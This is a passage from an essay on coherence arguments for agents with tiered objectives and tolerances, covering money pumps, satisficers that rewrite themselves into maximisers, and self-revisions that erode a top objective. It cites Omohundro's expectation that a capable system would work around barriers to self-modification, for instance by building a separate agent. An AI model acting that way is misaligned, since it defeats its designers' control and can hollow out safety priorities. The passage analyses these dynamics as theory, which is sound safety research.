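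Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so the assistant might just like that exact sequence of purchases. Grace replies that consistency depends on the agent's actual preferences, not only on its outward behaviour. In the designs discussed so far, those preferences are easy to inspect because the program contains the scores and the tolerance explicitly. An agent that works only from its pairs of scores has no hidden preference for being money-pumped.

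Grace is less sure about the second premise. In a footnote, she writes that it isn't clear that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, and she leaves the question for another time. She guesses that such creatures often do want to in practice.

In the full pump, the agent prefers the (4, 2) it began with to the (4, 0.5) it ends with, but in each of the three trades in between it also preferred what it received to what it gave up. The case for reform relies on the first preference and sets aside the other three. The agent could equally drop the first preference and keep the others, and then it would no longer object to being pumped.

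An agent with ranked objectives has a reason, though not a conclusive one, to keep the direct comparison. (4, 2) and (4, 0.5) tie exactly on the first objective, and a lower objective is supposed to at least decide exact ties. Exact priority, absolute thresholds and slack all rank this pair the same way, but they differ on trades within the tolerance.

A further advantage of slack over Tversky's pairwise rule is that a slack agent can choose from the whole list of final outcomes, so it has a present standard that supports a particular revision. It can also explain its change of mind, since it would have picked y′ from the start if it could have made one choice for the whole series.

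Grace expects reforms to leave an agent similar to how it started but less conflicted. For example, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as a passion for riding dolphins. Measuring the tolerance only once fits this description well because it leaves each individual choice unchanged.

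### Keeping the cycle and changing something else

An agent that knows its preferences are cyclic could keep them and make trading less attractive instead. For example, it could subtract an imaginary charge from each offer before comparing the offer with what it holds.

In the two-offer problem, a charge on the second objective can't lead the agent to y′. Both trades gain 1.5 on that objective, so a charge below 1.5 blocks neither and the agent ends with x′, while a charge of 1.5 or more blocks both and it ends with z. Such a charge also never stops the agent from paying to get from x back to z, because the first objective decides that trade.

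A charge on the first objective initially works better. Both trades are exactly at the edge of the tolerance, so even a charge of 0.1 blocks them. But the trader can respond with steps of 0.9 instead of 1. Only a charge as large as the tolerance stops every downward step, but it leaves the agent little use for its tolerance and makes it refuse improvements of up to 2 on its most important objective if they make the second any worse.

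Another defence is for the agent to remember which options it has turned down and resolve never to choose anything it ranks below one of them. This works in the two-offer problem, since the agent gives up z for y′ and then refuses x′, which it ranks below z. The policy is a good defence for an agent that merely finds some options impossible to compare, because its strict preferences needn't form a cycle.

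With a cycle, the policy can leave the agent with nothing it may choose. Suppose it holds z and the trader offers x, y, x and y in turn, with no fees:

1. It refuses x, because it prefers z.
2. It refuses y, because it ranks y below x, which it has turned down.
3. It may not keep z any longer, because it ranks z below y, which it has now turned down as well. It takes x.
4. It may not keep x, which it ranks below z, and it may not take y, which it ranks below x.

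The policy has also made it give up z for x, a trade it would have refused if it had no policy.

The agent can repair this by remembering only the best first score it has held or could have had, and refusing to go more than 1 below it as long as something better is open. The second objective decides among the options that remain. Leads of more than 1 on a single scale can't form a cycle, so this version avoids the same problem. The agent also doesn't need to forecast later offers. It ends with y′ in the two-offer problem and with (9, 2) in the descending series, as it does when the tolerance is measured once.

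It doesn't prevent every loss. A trader who conceals z can still charge the agent for a swap from y to x and back, as they could with any slack agent. But the trader can't repeat this with the same options, because once z has appeared the record stays at 4.

A record can also become out of date. If a road closes and the fastest journey now takes 40 minutes instead of 20, a driver who still measures from 20 will find that no route qualifies and will have to take the fastest one, however unpleasant. The agent needs to distinguish options it traded away from options that disappeared for other reasons, and the pair of scores doesn't contain that information.

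### Satisficers that become maximisers

An absolute threshold creates no preference cycles, but an agent that adopts one might not keep it. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. A maximiser with the same utility function will achieve at least as much expected utility, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. So if the agent can rewrite itself simply, and finding a good strategy is complicated, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target.

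Several commenters object that an agent already above its target has no incentive to change its rule. Armstrong answers that nothing stops it from changing either, since every action that meets the target is equally acceptable. A lower-priority objective breaks this tie. In the two-offer problem, an agent with a threshold of 3 can get y′, which it prefers to the z it would get under exact priority, so it has a definite reason not to become a maximiser of the first objective. But if the lower objective is to save effort, and rewriting the rule takes the least effort, the tie-break favours rewriting.

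A commenter called BruceyB gives a case in which the agent has to change to meet its target. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take either 9 or 10. Once she has won, 9 is enough, so she will take it. Before the toss, her expected total is therefore 8.5, below her target. If she were a maximiser, she would take the 10, and her expected total would be 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser.

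This applies to a threshold if the agent caps the expected total, but not if it caps each outcome. If Sally caps each outcome at 9, then 10 paperclips count as 9, both strategies are worth 8.5, and she has no reason to change her rule. Thresholded Q-learning caps action values, which are expected returns, so it can have this problem.

But Sally only needs to choose her whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, which doesn't require her to become a maximiser in general. Another commenter points out that an agent which always chooses complete strategies in advance would do this anyway, and could still use its original tie-breaking rule among all the strategies that meet the target. As in the two-offer problem, the trouble comes from applying the standard again halfway through.

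### Changes made by designers or training

None of the learners with slack described earlier can revise itself in this way. The designer sets their tolerance, and no action available to them changes it. The first three premises fail for such systems, regardless of which successor would be best.

Grace distinguishes three ways pressure towards consistency could act: the agent reforms itself, the process that produces it (design or selection) makes it more consistent, or consistent agents outcompete others. Only the first requires the agent to have its own reason to change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments apply only to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences. A trained system might have no such preferences and still be inconsistent in a way its makers dislike.

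The makers then have their own reason to change it. In one of Grace's examples, a person refuses to buy a red ball for $13, but their AI, which values red balls more on Tuesdays, buys one for $15 on a Tuesday. The AI isn't inconsistent, since it cares about the day, but together the person and the AI have done worse than they could have.

A designer who put safety first might reject the successor that a slack agent would choose. If the designer included the tolerance only because the scores are noisy, they could improve or average the measurements and then switch to exact priority. The agent can't tell from the number 1 in its program whether the designer meant it as an allowance or as a margin of error, and the two readings support different revisions.

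A development team can also reproduce the cycle unintentionally. Suppose it compares each new version of a system with the current one and accepts a safety loss of up to 1 point if performance improves. In the two-offer problem, the version that measures its tolerance once would replace the one with exact priority, and would then be replaced by the original rule. Ten releases could also each pass the test while losing 1 point, a total of 10 points. The team can prevent this by measuring safety loss from the safest version so far instead of the current one.

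Omohundro doubts that designers can prevent self-revision just by denying a system access to its code. If changing itself serves its goals, a capable system will look for a way around the barrier, perhaps by building a separate agent that works differently. So it matters which revisions the agent's preferences favour.

### How revisions can erode the top objective

Omohundro expects systems to try to preserve their utility functions, except in a few unusual cases, because a small change to their goals would affect everything they do afterwards and the results could be very bad by their present standards. An agent with a tolerance has weaker protection against such changes, because it may accept a small loss on its most important objective.

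Suppose the agent faces the descending offers again but can change the size of its tolerance before the series begins. With a tolerance of t, measured once from the start, it will end with (10 − t, 2t). At first t is 1, and the agent considers raising it to 2. That would lower its first score from 9 to 8 and raise its second from 2 to 4. The loss is within its tolerance, so it makes the change. With a tolerance of 2, it then accepts an increase to 4, which lowers its first score by another 2. It goes on to accept 8 and then 10. After these four revisions, each acceptable to the agent that made it, the first objective no longer has any influence on the series, and the agent ends with (0, 20).

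Measuring the tolerance once within the series doesn't prevent this, since each review starts from the current rule. The agent has to judge revisions from a fixed point too. If exact priority had been among the candidates at the first review, the best first score would have been 10, a tolerance of 2 would have fallen 2 short of it, and the agent would have stayed at 1. Adding exact priority later doesn't reverse the revision, because an agent already at a tolerance of 2 will compare its 8 with the 10 that exact priority offers, find the difference acceptable, and keep its rule.
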